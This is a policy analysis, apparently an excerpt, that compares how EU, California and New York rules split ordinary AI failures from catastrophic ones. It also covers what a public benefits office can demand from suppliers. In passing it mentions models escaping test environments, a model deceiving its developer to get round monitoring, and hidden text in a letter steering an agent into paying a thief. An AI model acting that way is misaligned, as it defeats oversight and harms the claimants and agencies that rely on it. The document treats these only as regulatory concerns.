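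The office cannot sensibly test whether either product could help with a weapon or a major cyberattack. It can ask for the developer's test results, which matter more for the agent because it will run inside the office's network. A model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability might need tighter limits there than in a public chatbot with no tools.

### The European Union's separate duties

The EU's AI Act separates failures partly by giving different duties to different companies. Suppliers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and unexpected conditions. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to change how the system behaves, for example by tampering with its training data. In the instructions for use, suppliers must also state the system's accuracy and how they measured it, so buyers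 will get at least part of a profile. The Act sets no numerical minimum, and these three duties don't cover offensive content.

A public authority's system is high-risk if it helps decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or is used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The duties for high-risk systems probably would not apply to the office's chatbot if it only explained the rules. They would apply to the agent if it could stop a benefit, but perhaps not if it only updated bank details, even though a wrong account number would also leave a claimant without money.

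Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have also delayed these duties. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the changes that took effect this December.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
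| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including the one on nudification apps; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and essential services |
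| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Europe's duties on severe risks therefore started 28 months before its accuracy duties for systems like the benefits agent. This counts against the view that ordinary failures always draw attention away from severe ones. It also shows a drawback of separation, since legislators could postpone one set of duties without changing the other. An office buying the agent today has to write its own accuracy terms.

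The severe risks come under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this category if its developer used at least 10^25 computing operations to train it, though the EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to these models, not to the systems other companies build with them.

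The chapter names four risks that a developer must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning help with or conduct of attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people

Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, gives major accidents and harm to democratic processes as examples. According to CSET, a developer must keep reassessing the risks and adding safeguards until every risk it has identified is acceptable. A model's inability to manipulate people doesn't count in its favour when the developer judges its hacking ability. But each developer defines "acceptable" for itself, much as companies choose their own thresholds under Singapore's kit.

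The chapter also sorts incidents into severity tiers, each with its own deadline for telling the authorities. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington research institute, lists the deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline is longer for a death than for a breach, so the tiers seem to reflect how fast harm might spread as well as how bad it is.

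Splitting the code into chapters also let companies sign only part of it. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the ones on copyright and transparency.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, deals only with catastrophe. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets two conditions for a "catastrophic risk". The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

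- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

California's SB 53 covers a failure only if it meets a casualty threshold and involves one of three listed kinds of conduct, so its scope is much narrower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. If a model's wrong dosage killed 60 patients in one hospital, the deaths would meet the threshold, but a factual error is not on the list of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct side by side, as if any one were enough.

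New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then rewrote it to match California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The table uses the amended text published by the New York State Senate.

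| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
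| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

In both states, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, which results would trigger safeguards and how it protects the model from theft. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state regular confidential summaries of risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false statements about any of this. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report critical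 incidents, but neither law provides the same penalty for failing to do so.

These laws come close to setting a minimum standard but don't set one. A developer chooses its own thresholds and can relax them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must wait for press reports, whistleblowers or its own suspicions. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that no California law sets a standard a frontier model must meet before release. Two newer laws deal with independent auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. CSIS reports that Illinois law does require outside evaluation.

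California may yet set minimum requirements for AI. In November 2026, a state report recommended baseline standards written by the government, compulsory independent testing, a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presents these as recommendations, and most would need new legislation.

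New York opened registration for large developers under its RAISE Act on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to pursue violations, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Other laws still cover ordinary failures, and both statutes expressly say they don't replace those laws. The PocketOS deletion, for example, would have fallen far below the threshold in SB 53. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that most state AI laws concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception. California has separate laws on companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud and government use of AI.

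### What developers give buyers

The largest AI developers had begun separating severe risks from ordinary ones before either state required it. A frontier safety framework is a developer's plan for severe risks. It names the dangerous abilities the developer will test for and the safeguards it will add when a model reaches a given level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, each with its own "High" and "Critical" levels. A model's biology result does not change a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity.

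System cards also report ordinary failures, and buyers often get both kinds of result in the same document. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes both the cybersecurity rating and results on refusals, lost data and hidden instructions. California and New York encourage this by letting developers meet their reporting duty through a system card.

But the only results these state laws require are those on catastrophic risk. A developer could publish everything SB 53 requires without disclosing how often its model invents facts or leaks records. It may also redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why. The benefits office might buy its agent from a company that had adapted someone else's model, and the original model's system card couldn't show how often the adapted version redirects payments.

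So the office needs the developer's framework and card, and test results from whoever built the product. The framework and card are usually public, but a buyer has to ask for the test results, and the American cities' experience suggests that many suppliers will refuse unless the contract depends on it.

### The costs of separation

More requirements mean more work. If an expert takes three minutes to check each of the chatbot's 1,000 answers, that test alone takes 50 hours. The 3,000 agent tasks are quicker to mark because software can compare each payment record with what it should contain. A small council could not do all this for every purchase. That is a good reason for councils to share tests, which they can do without adding up the results.

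The burden on developers looks modest, at least in the United States. A company with revenue above $500 million can write one framework and one system card for both California and New York, and report incidents to both within the shorter deadline. New York also requires developers to file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years, and contribute to the cost of oversight. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* is more concerned with what happens if another five or ten states adopt their own definitions. Michigan's bill, for example, has no computing power test and covers companies that spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model.

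Several regulators could each hold only part of the evidence. California and New York both keep incident reports out of their public records. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Congress could also replace the state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such proposal from June, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

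Some failures fit several rules, or none. Suppose hidden text in a claimant's letter makes the benefits agent send $2 million to a thief. The office can apply the contract's terms on leaks and mistaken payments together, as long as it doesn't collect the same loss twice. Responsibility under the law is less clear. In Europe, the company that built the agent would be responsible for its cybersecurity from December 2027 if the system counts as high-risk. The developer of the underlying model has duties about systemic risk, but a $2 million loss is unlikely to qualify. Each company could blame the other, so the contract should name one of them to restore the money before they settle who was at fault.

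Disputes about how severe an incident must be to count are harder to avoid. California's announcement mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. SB 53 seems meant to catch such incidents, but it treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or leads to harm on the catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and the model wasn't in a test designed to provoke it. Many harmless escapes would therefore go unreported, although the refining industry counts comparable small events as warnings of large ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has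 to secure.

The threshold for models is no clearer. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, finds only three models above 10^26 operations by May 2026, from two companies. Part of the gap may exist because the law also covers developers that have begun training a model or intend to use that much computing power. Outsiders also have to guess how much computing power a company used. Better training methods let smaller models match larger ones, so a model could become dangerous without crossing the threshold. In 2024, a year before signing SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill with a similar threshold. He warned that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

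Separation could also break up the coalition behind AI safety, though there is little sign of this in California. The state has passed laws on both subjects, and Alondra Nelson, who argued in 2024 for a broad meaning of "safety", was one of the four experts who advised on November's proposals for frontier models. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones passed. Opponents have less to object to in a narrow bill, even if it may attract fewer enthusiasts.

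### Whether companies changed what they test

There is little evidence so far that separate rules have changed companies' tests. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. The index came out before SB 53 took effect, so it shows that testing had room to improve but not whether it has improved since.

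Companies also influenced legislators. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and objected only that not all of them reported consistently. CSIS describes the successful state bills as mirroring industry practice. A company that already did what the law requires did not need to change its tests, though it now faces a penalty if it stops.

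Harmful manipulation is the most suggestive case. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its framework in April 2025, three months before the European code listed manipulation as one of its four risks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. Google had already been researching manipulation, so the code may have affected only the timing of the addition, or may have had no effect.

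The effect on disclosure is easier to establish, because developers must now publish their frameworks by law and can no longer quietly withdraw them. Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy. California's Office of Emergency Services must report annually on critical safety incidents starting 1 January 2027, and New York's office must do the same starting a year later. Both offices' reports will combine incidents and omit company names, so buyers will not be able to tell which supplier's model was involved.
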